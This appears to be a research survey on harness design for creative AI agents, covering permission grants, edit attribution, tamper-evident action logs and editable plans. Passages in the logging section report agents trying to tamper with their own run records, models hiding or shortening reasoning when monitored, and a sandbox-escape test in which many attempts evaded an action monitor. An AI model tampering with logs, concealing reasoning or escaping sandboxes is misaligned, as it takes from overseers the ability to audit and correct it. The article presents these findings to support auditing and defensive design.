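Suppose the user clicks on shot 10 and writes "make this one now". That request is qₜ. The bridge gives the agent a *capability manifest*, Γₜ, which lists the node types, editing operations, tools and files available in the project. It also derives an *execution grant*, Ωₜ, which limits what the agent may do for this request. Here the grant might cover one call to the video generator and changes to n6, and leave out email and all the other shots. The actions open to the agent are then

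Aₜ = A(Ωₜ, Γₜ, Cₜ, qₜ)

In words, Aₜ contains the actions that are relevant to the request, given the current canvas, and that the manifest and grant both permit. The agent picks one of them, aₜ. Once the harness has carried it out, the state-transition rule F produces the next canvas:

Cₜ₊₁ = F(Cₜ, aₜ, oₜ, fₜ, rₜ)

The observation oₜ is what the tool returned, such as a six-second clip and a $4 charge. The feedback fₜ, such as a note that the coat has turned blue, comes from the user, a critic model or an automatic check. The follow-up decision rₜ might be to retry this shot and leave the rest alone. F writes all of this to the canvas, including the failed clip. JarvisHub also saves each turn in a trajectory record.

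With access to the whole project folder, the film agent could recut the ending while it makes shot 10. A grant for n6 alone prevents this, but the bridge has to work out from an ordinary sentence how much to allow. "Make this one now" is easy to interpret. "Make her look warmer" could mean changing the coat, the lighting in five shots or the script. If the grant is too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for more access, and if it is too wide, it protects very little.

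The feedback term fₜ in the formula can come from a person or a model, and the two should not count equally. A critic's approval of n4 means a model found no fault with the coat, while the user's approval means the user wants it. If the harness stores both as "approved", the agent may treat the critic's opinion as a commitment from the user.

JarvisHub demonstrates the design on a short drama, a photography website and a slide deck for a machine-learning lecture, with GPT-5.5 as the main agent. It shows the working canvas and the finished piece for each, and describes the demonstrations as qualitative. They are decent evidence that an agent can do long creative work on a canvas and leave a readable project behind. The demonstrations don't test whether people steer such an agent better than one with a chat window and a folder.

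The bridge can check that an action is permitted and well formed, but it cannot guarantee that a creative decision is correct, as JarvisHub acknowledges. For example, if the agent places the heroine in her green coat in front of a green hedge, the edit is valid even though she is barely visible.

### What counts as one node

Comments and approvals need stable identifiers to stay attached to the right things when the agent regenerates something. Suppose the user has commented on shot 5 and approved it, and the agent then makes a new take. Giving the new take a new identifier would leave the comment on the old take, but reusing the old identifier would carry over an approval the user never gave the new one. The simplest solution is to give shot 5 one identifier for its place in the film and each take its own. A comment like "she should look tired here" then belongs to the shot, and an approval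 belongs to the take. The timeline can also refer to the shot, so a new take appears everywhere the film uses that shot.

How precisely the user can steer depends on the size of the nodes. Wang and colleagues point out that editing operations have to match the representation. A system that stores separate objects but can only regenerate the whole artifact gives little local control, and precise editing tools help little if the part to be changed isn't stored separately. If the heroine's reference image is one flat picture, for example, her coat is not an object in the graph, and the generator may change other things when the user asks it to change only the coat. A layered image would make the coat selectable. ReDesign, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, recovers editable layers from flat designs and can retry one component while keeping the others.

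Splitting the project into smaller pieces doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues recommend recording the commitments that later decisions must preserve, change or check, and using only as much structure as needed. They consider a light representation or plain generation enough for a short task with few dependencies. For the film, a reasonable rule is to make something a separate node if the user may want to approve or reject it on its own, or if several other artifacts depend on it. The coat meets both conditions, but its buttons probably meet neither.

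The fields also have to mean something to the person editing them. For *Designing with Cinematic Language*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten video creators (six experienced filmmakers and four design students). One filmmaker could spend a whole afternoon generating variations to get a single scene right, because prompts gave too little control. One student wanted a character to feel isolated but didn't know whether to change the framing, the composition or the camera movement, so a panel of camera settings would not have helped.

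CineAssist puts two editable layers between the request and the video. The agent turns a vague request into a short statement of intent, which the user confirms, and then proposes camera setups that the user can adjust in a 3D editor. In the film's graph, the statement of intent and the camera setup could be two linked nodes. A user who dislikes shot 9 could then tell whether the agent misunderstood the mood or chose a poor camera angle for it.

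### State that the user cannot see

JarvisHub's design rules out a separate hidden project state and requires every accepted action to start from the observed canvas and go back through the bridge. Some state nearly always remains outside the canvas, though. JarvisHub has a memory that carries user preferences and earlier decisions from turn to turn. tldraw's *Agent starter kit*, a template for building canvas agents, keeps the chat history, to-do list and current mode in separate software components.

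It is sensible to keep some internal variables off the canvas, but users should be able to find, read and correct any state that could change the next artifact. Suppose a user once called a street scene too bright, and the agent noted that they like muted colors. A month later, all their films look gray, and the user can't find the cause because the note doesn't appear in any of the graphs.

The creators whom He and colleagues interviewed wanted the system to learn their recurring choices, but they also wanted to inspect, change or reject what it had learned, and to control where it applied. Wang and colleagues suggest labeling each stored preference as stable, specific to one project, provisional or inferred. Under this scheme, "likes muted colors" would first be labeled as inferred if it came from a single remark about one street.

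### When the user and the agent edit at once

Shared editing creates conflicts, and the best evidence on these comes from designers working in Figma, a design program. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) first gave ten professionals an agent that built web pages step by step on the same canvas. The designers liked seeing it work and often wanted to intervene. But the agent did not distinguish the designer's changes from its own, so it sometimes reverted or misread what a designer had just done. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent was working, even though they could see what it was doing.

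The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO. It summarizes the user's actions separately from its own, gives the user's actions priority, and revises its plan only if those actions conflict with the plan or point in a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for 255 turns, each consisting of one request and the agent's work on it. In 86 of these, about a third, the designer worked on the canvas while the agent was running. Some designers finished a task the agent had not reached yet. Others edited one element to show the agent what they wanted, often a detail such as spacing that they found easier to adjust than to describe. Designers stopped the agent in only 7% of turns.

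Attribution may not have caused the change, because the second study had different participants and CLEO also let people stop the agent or give it new instructions mid-run. Still, an agent probably can't respect a person's edits if it can't distinguish them from other edits, so a harness should record who made every change.

How the harness should handle simultaneous edits depends on the material. For text, software can merge them. *CoWriter* (2026) lets a person and an agent write in one document and combines their changes with Yjs, a protocol designed to handle concurrent updates without conflicts. The user can view what the agent changed in each message. Merging guarantees a consistent file, but the story can still contradict itself. If the user changes a character's coat from red to green in scene 1 while the agent writes about its red sleeve in scene 4, the software will keep both edits.

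Another option is to prevent the agent from editing the document directly. In the shared editor that Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) built for *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, agents reply in comments. Fourteen teams used it on their own writing projects for a week. This protects people's text, but a person has to add the agent's results to the document, which would be tedious for a film with hundreds of artifacts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise: the agent edits the shared work, but the interface marks its changes and flags a conflict when the agent and a person edit the same region.

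Edits to pictures and clips do not merge like edits to text. If the user repaints the collar while the agent is altering the same image, the safest outcome is to keep both versions, with the user's as the current one. Slow jobs can also return results that are already out of date. Suppose the agent starts shot 10 from the plain green coat, and the user repaints the collar while the clip is still rendering. The clip then arrives with the old collar, even though it is the newest file in the project. In Fan and colleagues' model of a harness, the stored state tracks pending jobs and ties each late result to its original request. If the request also records which version of the coat it used, the harness can mark the clip as stale on arrival.

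### When the project outgrows the context

The harness has to choose which parts of the project to show the agent each time it acts, because a model can take in only so much text and so many images at once. Fan and colleagues also caution that a longer input does not ensure that the model uses distant material reliably.

The drawing agent described in tldraw's *AI integrations* receives a screenshot of the visible part of the canvas, simplified descriptions of the shapes in it, and a rougher account of clusters elsewhere, along with the user's selection, recent actions, and the conversation. This suits a whiteboard, where people usually talk about what is in front of them, but in a film project the relevant material may be far away on the canvas. If shot 10 is in view and the approved coat is at the other end, a rough account of "a cluster of images" is no use. The harness can instead start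 from the node the agent is about to change, follow its links to the script and the references, and include those wherever they are.

A search along the links of shot 10 might miss the remark "No hoods", because it is attached to a rejected image from which the agent made nothing. The harness could store the remark as a rule about the heroine and include it whenever she appears. Fan and colleagues recommend labeling each item in memory as a requirement from the source material, an accepted output, a superseded version or a rejected candidate. The last two are easy to confuse. The user once wanted the red coat, so it is superseded, but never wanted the hood, which was rejected.

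Leaving something out of the agent's context must not delete it from the project. The user also needs a way to see what the agent was shown at each step. Otherwise, when a hood turns up in shot 11, nobody can tell whether the agent ignored the remark or never received it.

### What agentic video systems write down

Fan and colleagues' October 2026 survey shows that existing systems cover the parts of a project unevenly. At the script stage, MovieAgent breaks a film into scenes and shots and attaches the requirements for characters, subtitles and sound to each shot. FRAMEWORKERS instead keeps an editable list of production tasks and stores the resulting artifacts in a shared workspace. The form of the record affects how much control it gives. A generator may interpret a written instruction such as "slow dolly-in" loosely, while a 3D engine follows a stored camera path exactly.

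For references, the survey separates what stays fixed about a character from what changes. If the heroine takes off her coat in shot 6, shot 7 needs the same face without the coat, and a single reference image would bring the coat back. MVAgent therefore keeps her lasting appearance separate from her state at the end of the previous shot. GroundShot checks any reference taken from generated footage before storing it, so that a bad early shot does not become the model for later ones. It also makes the most reusable shots first, even if they come later in the story. A user watching such a run might need to be told why shot 8 was made before shot 2.

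Several systems generate competing clips. AniMaker judges them in the context of the story, and VISTA compares them in pairs. At the editing stage, LAVE turns a person's requests into timeline operations, while EditDuet uses one agent to edit the video and a second to criticize the cut so the first can revise it. Both keep a timeline that someone can inspect after each operation, but only LAVE is designed for a person to guide the next one.

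Generating a whole scene at once can remove the need for most of these records. HoloCine does this and reports that characters stay the same across shots with no outside bookkeeping. The harness then doesn't have to supply the right reference each time, which is a common source of error. However, this works only within the scene the model can take in, and it leaves the user nothing to open and correct. Explicit records also let the agent remake one shot without changing the others. Better generators will probably make records less necessary for keeping the coat the same color from shot to shot, but the agent will still need to know which color the user approved.

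### What commercial tools let users see

Commercial products are moving toward visible, editable projects. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) added a Plan Mode to the agent in Firefly, its creative studio, so that users can review, edit and approve a plan before work starts or let the agent start without review. Users can choose the model for a session and save characters, colors and brand rules to apply across projects, a form of memory that they write themselves and can see. The agent also works in Firefly Boards, a canvas where users develop mood boards and storyboards during the conversation, and a new tool, Firefly Graph, stores repeatable workflows.

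Two further features exist only as previews. International Business Times' *Adobe Unveils Firefly AI Video Editor Upgrades at MAX 2026* (2026) describes a dashboard where users will follow agents that run in the background and review their work before approving it, with a beta due in early 2027. According to TV Technology's *Adobe Upgrades Creative Suite*, Adobe also plans to let other companies' agents change native project files in Photoshop, Premiere and similar programs. People and agents would then share a file that professionals already know how to inspect and repair, which is an advantage over a new kind of canvas.

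JarvisHub lists several other products that organize creative projects around an agent, including Claude Design, Google Stitch and TapNow. It objects that outsiders can see these products' features but not how they represent a project, check an action or repair a failure. A user can still learn something from the outside by repainting a collar, asking the agent to change something else, and checking whether the repainted collar is still there.

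## Recording what the agent did

The graph stores what the project contains, but the user needs the action log to find out why shot 10 cost $8 instead of $4, or who agreed to send the client a preview. Most of the evidence on how to keep this log comes from outside creative work. JarvisHub provides a log format from creative work, but the measurements of logging come from synthetic workloads and a few coding runs, and the tests of models' written reasoning come from mathematics and security.

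### Why the harness writes the log

The harness carries out every tool call, so it has the exact request and result, even if the call fails or the model later loses the early part of its context. This makes the harness a much better source than the model's recollection.

An agent that can write to its own log can also alter it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents tried to tamper with their own run records. The harness should therefore give the agent read-only access to its log.

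*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a simple method, which is to wrap every tool in code that writes a log entry before each call, another after it, and a separate one if the call fails. Whoever adds a new tool then doesn't have to remember to log anything. Yu argues that many agent frameworks log inconsistently because each module does its own logging. The entry before the call is useful for slow jobs. If the harness crashes while shot 10 is rendering, the user finds an entry for the start of the call but none for its end, and knows that a paid job may still be running.

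### What one entry contains

*JarvisHub* records a run as a *trajectory*, a list with one tuple for each of its T turns:

τ = {(qₜ, Cₜ, Γₜ, Ωₜ, aₜ, oₜ, fₜ, rₜ, Cₜ₊₁)}, for t = 1, …, T

The tuple gives the order of turns but no clock time. It also has no field for reversal, although JarvisHub saves checkpoints. The entries below add clock time and a reversal field, and list the affected artifacts separately so that nobody has to compare two canvases to find them.

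Suppose the first take of shot 10 comes back with a blue coat. The agent asks before paying for another, the user agrees, and entry 213 records a good second take. The user then wants the client to see it.

| Field | Entry 212: make shot 10 | Entry 214: send a preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:02 to 14:05 | Tuesday, 15:10 |
| Request, qₜ | "Make this one now", with shot 10 selected | "Send this to the client", with the second take selected |
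| State before, Cₜ | Version 211: shot 10 planned, plain green coat approved | Version 213: second take finished |
| Tools on offer, Γₜ | Image, video and email | Image, video and email |
| Permission in force, Ωₜ | One video call; changes to shot 10 only | One email, approved by the user at 15:09 after seeing the file and the address |
| Tool and arguments, aₜ | Video generator: model version, prompt, random seed, green coat as reference | Email: address, message, second take |
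| Result, oₜ | A six-second clip; $4 charged | Mail server accepted the message |
| Feedback, fₜ | Critic model: the coat has turned blue | None yet |
| Follow-up, rₜ | Ask the user about a second take | Stop |
| State after, Cₜ₊₁ | Version 212: first take added | Version 214: second take marked as sent |
| Affected artifacts | Shot 10 and its first take, with links to the coat and the script | Second take |
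| Handle for reversal | Return to version 211; the $4 stays spent | None; a correction email can follow |

Entry 212 gives the reason for the extra $4 and shows that the agent stayed within its grant. Entry 214 shows what the user had seen when they approved the email. A bare "approved: yes" would be little help if the client later complained about receiving the wrong take.

A good-looking result can come from a bad process, which JarvisHub gives as another reason to study the whole trajectory in creative work. If the second take of shot 10 looks fine, the user can't tell from the clip whether the agent used the approved coat or ignored it and happened to get a similar green. If the agent ignored it, the next shot may well go wrong.

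*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a different schema, designed for disputes. It separates the *intent*, the action the model proposed, from the *execution*, what actually ran. The two can differ if, for example, the harness shortens an overlong prompt and cuts off "plain, no hood". The schema also records which safety rules the harness applied, what material the agent drew on, which versions of the agent and its tools were running, and which agent delegated the task. It has no place for a remark about taste or for the state of the canvas, so a film agent would need parts of both schemas.

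Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the difference is probably larger than it would be in real use. Someone making a film with an agent would still have a similar problem, since a text search for "red coat" would find every prompt that mentions one, including "no longer a red coat".

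### Snapshots and replay

The harness can keep earlier states of the project by saving a *snapshot*, a full copy of the state, after each step. Alternatively, it can store only the events and rebuild any state by *replay*, applying the events in order from a known state. Each replay step applies F, JarvisHub's rule for producing the next canvas, to one recorded event.

Snapshots are quick to open, but the user has to compare two of them to see what changed. Events show each change directly, but rebuilding a recent state from them takes longer as the log grows. Many databases combine the two methods. If the harness saves a snapshot after every hundredth entry, it can recover the state after entry 212 by loading snapshot 200 and applying the next twelve events.

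Replay works only if the harness logs every change as an event, including the user's own edits. If the user repaints the collar between two agent turns, a snapshot at the start of the next turn includes the new collar, but replaying a log of only the agent's actions would rebuild the project with the old one.

Replaying the log must also not run the tools again. Image and video generators usually start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a different face. Fixing the random seed helps, but the result may still change if the provider updates the model or runs it on different hardware. Because F needs the observation oₜ, a harness that stored the prompt for shot 5 but not the clip cannot rebuild the canvas the user approved. Running the tools again would also cost another $4 per shot and send the client a second email.

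The harness can keep every output while storing each one only once. Suppose the film takes 120 tool calls and ends up with 36 clips of 20 MB each, or 720 MB in all. If the project grows steadily and the harness copies all of it after every call, the copies average 360 MB and total about 43 GB. If the harness instead stores each clip once and has snapshots point to it, the total stays close to 720 MB.

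Nobody seems to have measured which mixture suits creative agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions, and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it.

### Detecting changes to the log

Even if the agent can't write to the log, a person with access to the files can still alter it. A studio, for example, might want to add an approval that the client never gave. Agent Flight Recorder makes such changes detectable with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing the data even slightly produces a completely different fingerprint.

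1. The recorder writes each event in a standard byte format, so that identical events always have identical hashes.
2. It stores the full content separately. The log itself gets a short record with the hash of that content, a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool.
3. It adds the hash of the previous record. If eᵢ is record i and H is the hash function, then eᵢ contains H(eᵢ₋₁), which links the records into a chain.
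4. After every 100 events, say, it combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This is the root of a *Merkle tree*, Mₜ, where t now numbers the batches.
5. It joins this root to the one before, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where ‖ means placing one after the other, and publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain.

Suppose someone changes entry 214 to show a different recipient. The entry's hash changes, but entry 215 still contains the old hash, so a verifier finds the mismatch. An intruder could recompute every later hash to produce a consistent false history, but that history would not match a root that is already public.

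Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every reordering, but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, because no event follows the last one to expose a change to it. The Merkle trees revealed the edit and the deletion that the chain missed. Only the published roots revealed a *fork*, where someone shows different people different histories that each look valid.

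Recording added very little overhead. Each event took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At that size, the 120 records for the film would take up about 61 KB. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network. These figures come mainly from synthetic events without media files. Hashing a video clip would take longer, but the added time would be negligible compared with the minutes it takes to generate the clip.

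None of this helps with an action that was never logged. If the agent finds a password for the video generator and uses it to call the generator from its own script, the harness records nothing and the chain still verifies. Keeping such passwords inside the harness is safer, because the agent then can't call the generator any other way. The user can also compare the log with outside records. If the generator's bill lists fifteen clips and the log only fourteen, a clip was generated without being logged. The chain also can't establish that an entry was true when it was written. If an intruder controls the machine and the harness writes a false entry, the chain preserves that entry.

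For one person making a short film, a copy of the log on another machine is probably enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral record-keeper. In a film project, the dispute might be between a studio and its client over who approved a scene.

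### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A log could store this text as the explanation for each action. Yu's audit trail is meant to include it. Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out because its form varies between models, it can raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and providers may forbid customers to log it.

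The agent's reasoning text can be valuable evidence when it reveals a problem. If the agent writes that the coat has turned blue but the user may not notice, the user learns something that the tool call wouldn't show. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in the tampering attempts that OpenAI disclosed. But reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, and that evidence is getting weaker.

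The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and measures *monitorability*, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system that misbehaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

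One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it managed problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability can choose a camera angle while writing little or nothing about the choice.

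Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, researchers told models to change their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less.

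These tests show what models can do when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use. The tested models also struggled to keep content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in its reasoning, but found it less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some architectural changes to stronger unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning to greater control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

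Actions alone don't reveal everything either. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

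No one seems to have run such tests on creative agents, where there is usually less to hide. For the film, if the provider allows it, the harness can reasonably store the reasoning in a separate field labeled as the model's statement. This record shows that the model wrote those words before the call. If the agent wrote that it was using the green coat but the call's arguments contain the red one, the user should trust the arguments.

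### What the rules require

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them is *auditability*, which means that authorized people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterward. Under this principle, the agent's developer builds the logging and gives users a way to inspect it. The deployer protects the log from tampering and sets up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer keeps their records consistent. The developer's log should include the plans that the agent rejected and the information that influenced its decisions. These are hard to obtain except from the agent's written reasoning, which is the least reliable kind of log entry.

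Unlike the principle, which is guidance, Article 12 of the EU AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the purposes of these records as identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

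The duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed it, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

These areas do not include making films, websites or slide decks, so an ordinary creative agent very likely falls outside Article 12. But the use matters more than the type of software, so an agent that edits job applicants' video interviews and also ranks the applicants could well count as high-risk.

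A different duty already applies to creative tools. Under Article 50, providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to add the marks. Article 50 covers labeling content rather than recording an agent's actions, but a log that shows which files came from a generator makes it easier to label the right ones.

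### Storage, privacy and copyright

Media takes up nearly all of the storage space. In the film, the 36 clips use more than 10,000 times as much space as the 120 log records. Deleting the rejected takes would therefore free a lot of space, but the user could no longer restore or view them. A small preview of each take, kept with its log entry, would use little space and still let the user see what they had rejected.

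A complete log is also sensitive because it may contain the client's address, an actor's face, and ideas the user tried once and wants kept private. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. This protection works when the audit is cooperative, but a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it.

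Encryption also lets the harness delete material without breaking the chain. The log contains only a hash of the content, so if the harness destroys the key, the content becomes unreadable but the hashes still match. The recorder can derive each event's key again from the batch key, so it must also destroy or replace the batch key, after re-encrypting anything else in the batch that the user wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European privacy law, which partly depends on what the remaining metadata reveal.

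Copyright is a problem because the log holds copies of everything the agent used, including reference photos and music that may never appear in the film. The user may have permission to use this material but not to share it. JarvisHub proposes using recorded trajectories to train future agents, and says that this requires consent, anonymization and copyright review. The log also shows in detail how a filmmaker works, including every draft they rejected and the reason they gave. A filmmaker who agrees to logging so that they can repair their own film shouldn't be assumed to have agreed to let a company train on the log.

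## Settling the plan and deciding when the agent should ask

The action log shows afterward why shot 10 cost $8. A plan, the list of steps an agent intends to take, lets the user object before the agent spends anything. No plan covers every detail, so the agent has to decide, for each gap, whether to ask the user or guess. Most of the evidence on planning and asking comes from web browsing, literature searches and office tasks, often with a model playing the user. Only one of the studies involved creative work, and it had eight participants.

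### Plans that people can edit

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, July 2025) describes Microsoft Research's open-source prototype for tasks on the web, in code and in files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or describe a change in chat, and work begins only after the user accepts the plan. The steps are in plain language because a plan written as a program, although more flexible, would be harder for users to understand.

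Once the run has started, the user can pause it or take over the browser. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one and waits for approval again. Magentic-UI treats the user as a member of the agent team, with a written description of when to call on them. It instructs the lead agent to try the other agents first and turn to the user only for clarification or when the work is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying out the system, since they had no data on when to interrupt users.

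The Magentic-UI paper estimates how much a person's help might improve the agent's accuracy by having a model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing and reading files. Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. With a simulated user that had no solution plans but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly.

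These gains may not carry over to real users. The better-informed simulated user had a worked solution to each task, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. Someone making a film has no such solution, although they do have tastes that the agent can't look up.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium passes. Participants often edited the plan first, usually to add personal preferences. Several complained that the agent did not work their changes into the plan. Some wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get all the agent's questions at once. But three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting the change themselves. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether an editable plan improved people's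 results.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2024) presents a system that lets users keep changing the plan after work has started. It is designed for scientists who keep their project notes in a document. The agent writes its plan into the document, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. The user can run one step at a time or the whole plan, edit the result of any step, and then change the steps that follow. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them.

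Users can plan a pause in advance by assigning a step to themselves. In the film, the user could add a "choose the coat" step for themselves between "draw the heroine" and "generate shot 1". The run would then stop for that choice even if the agent had no information that the coat mattered.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window in a lab study. Sixteen researchers used each system for about 25 minutes, in varying order, on open questions from their own projects. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same search tools.

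| Measure | Cocoa | Chat | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I could easily steer the system" (median, out of 5) | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 | No |
| General usefulness (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Share of time inspecting results | 33.6% | 54.1% | Yes |
| Share of time working on results (in chat, by asking for edits) | 15.2% | 3.1% | Yes |

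No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than chat. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They felt more in control and spent more of their time changing things than with chat, but they did not find the results more useful. The comparison can't show which feature helped, because the chat had no editable plan. Feng and colleagues mention a chat with an editable plan as another strong baseline.

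In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and writing arguments. A short test may therefore underestimate how much of a creative project people want to do themselves.

### More powerful editing, slightly worse plans

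In May 2026, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues) tested whether better editing tools lead to better plans, using AMBIPOM, a system that displays a plan as a graph of steps. In the basic version, people could edit single steps and links, or write a comment that the model used to rewrite the whole plan. The full version added *targeted feedback*, where the user selects some steps and the model rewrites only those. It also let people merge steps or split one into several, by hand or with the model's help.

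Thirteen employees of an industrial research lab each repaired flawed plans for eight questions, four with each version. They reported less mental effort when editing the graph with the full version (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but they succeeded on 33 of 52 tasks (63.5%) with it, compared with 37 of 52 (71.2%) with the basic version. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra tools gave no large improvement.

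A second experiment, without human participants, suggests one reason. The researchers damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to produce 1,150 broken ones, and gave a model written instructions for repairing each. They then ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic problems. Of these, 84% gave the right answer when the model had rewritten the whole plan, compared with 54.5% when it had been given only the selected steps to rewrite. Giving it the whole plan but having it rewrite only the selected steps raised this to 65.7%. Targeted feedback always left the rest of the plan unchanged, but some repairs needed changes outside the selection.

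The same thing could easily happen in a film. If the user selects the chase scene and writes "make this shorter", the music may also need to change. A sensible harness would let the agent propose changes elsewhere in the plan and show them to the user before applying them. Rewriting the whole plan need not change much of it, since in this benchmark it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, whatever the type of repair.

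Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they began accepting results that merely looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is making sure an edit fits the rest of the plan, and that tools for faster editing do little to help.

### Showing the agent's assumptions

A plan's steps can all be reasonable and still omit the decision the user cares about. For example, "Draw the heroine" leaves the color of her coat open. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (November 2026), Wang and Pushkarna of Google DeepMind describe the Proactive Co-Creator (PaCC), which shows users how it has interpreted their prompt before it makes an image, story or video. They worry about *anchoring*, where people who see a polished picture may start correcting it and stop pursuing what they originally wanted.

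PaCC has four main controls:

- Clarifying questions, each with three to five suggested answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves that one choice to the model.
- A *belief graph* of the people, things and relationships in the scene. Solid borders mark what the user stated and dashed borders mark what the model inferred. The user can edit both, along with details such as a cat's breed.
- Settings for the whole piece, such as lighting, camera angle and pacing.
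- A choice of three levels of initiative. For a cats' party, the low level keeps to what the prompt contains, the medium level might add a party table, and the high level a disco ball.

PaCC then combines the user's choices into a revised prompt, which the user can check before generation. The dashed borders would be especially useful in a long project. If the user writes only "a heroine in a coat", a dashed border around "red" shows that the agent chose the color, so nobody would mistake it for the user's decision a month later.

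Eight people from the researchers' institution tried PaCC for 30 minutes after a 10-minute demonstration. Five worked in AI research or engineering and two were practicing designers. They rated its effect on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant a stronger feeling. The average was 4.09 for their sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. The clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight rated as giving them more agency than their usual tools.

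This study can establish very little, and Wang and Pushkarna themselves call its findings exploratory. Participants used only PaCC, so they had to compare it with other tools from memory. They were also colleagues of its developers, and the researchers deliberately measured their feelings, not whether the results needed fewer corrections or matched what they wanted.

One participant commented that, after choosing among suggested options at every stage, they no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Suggested answers can evidently anchor people too, which is a problem for the whole approach. An agent could reduce this risk by asking an open question first ("What is she wearing?") and offering suggestions only if the user has no answer.

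### Approving a plan and trusting it

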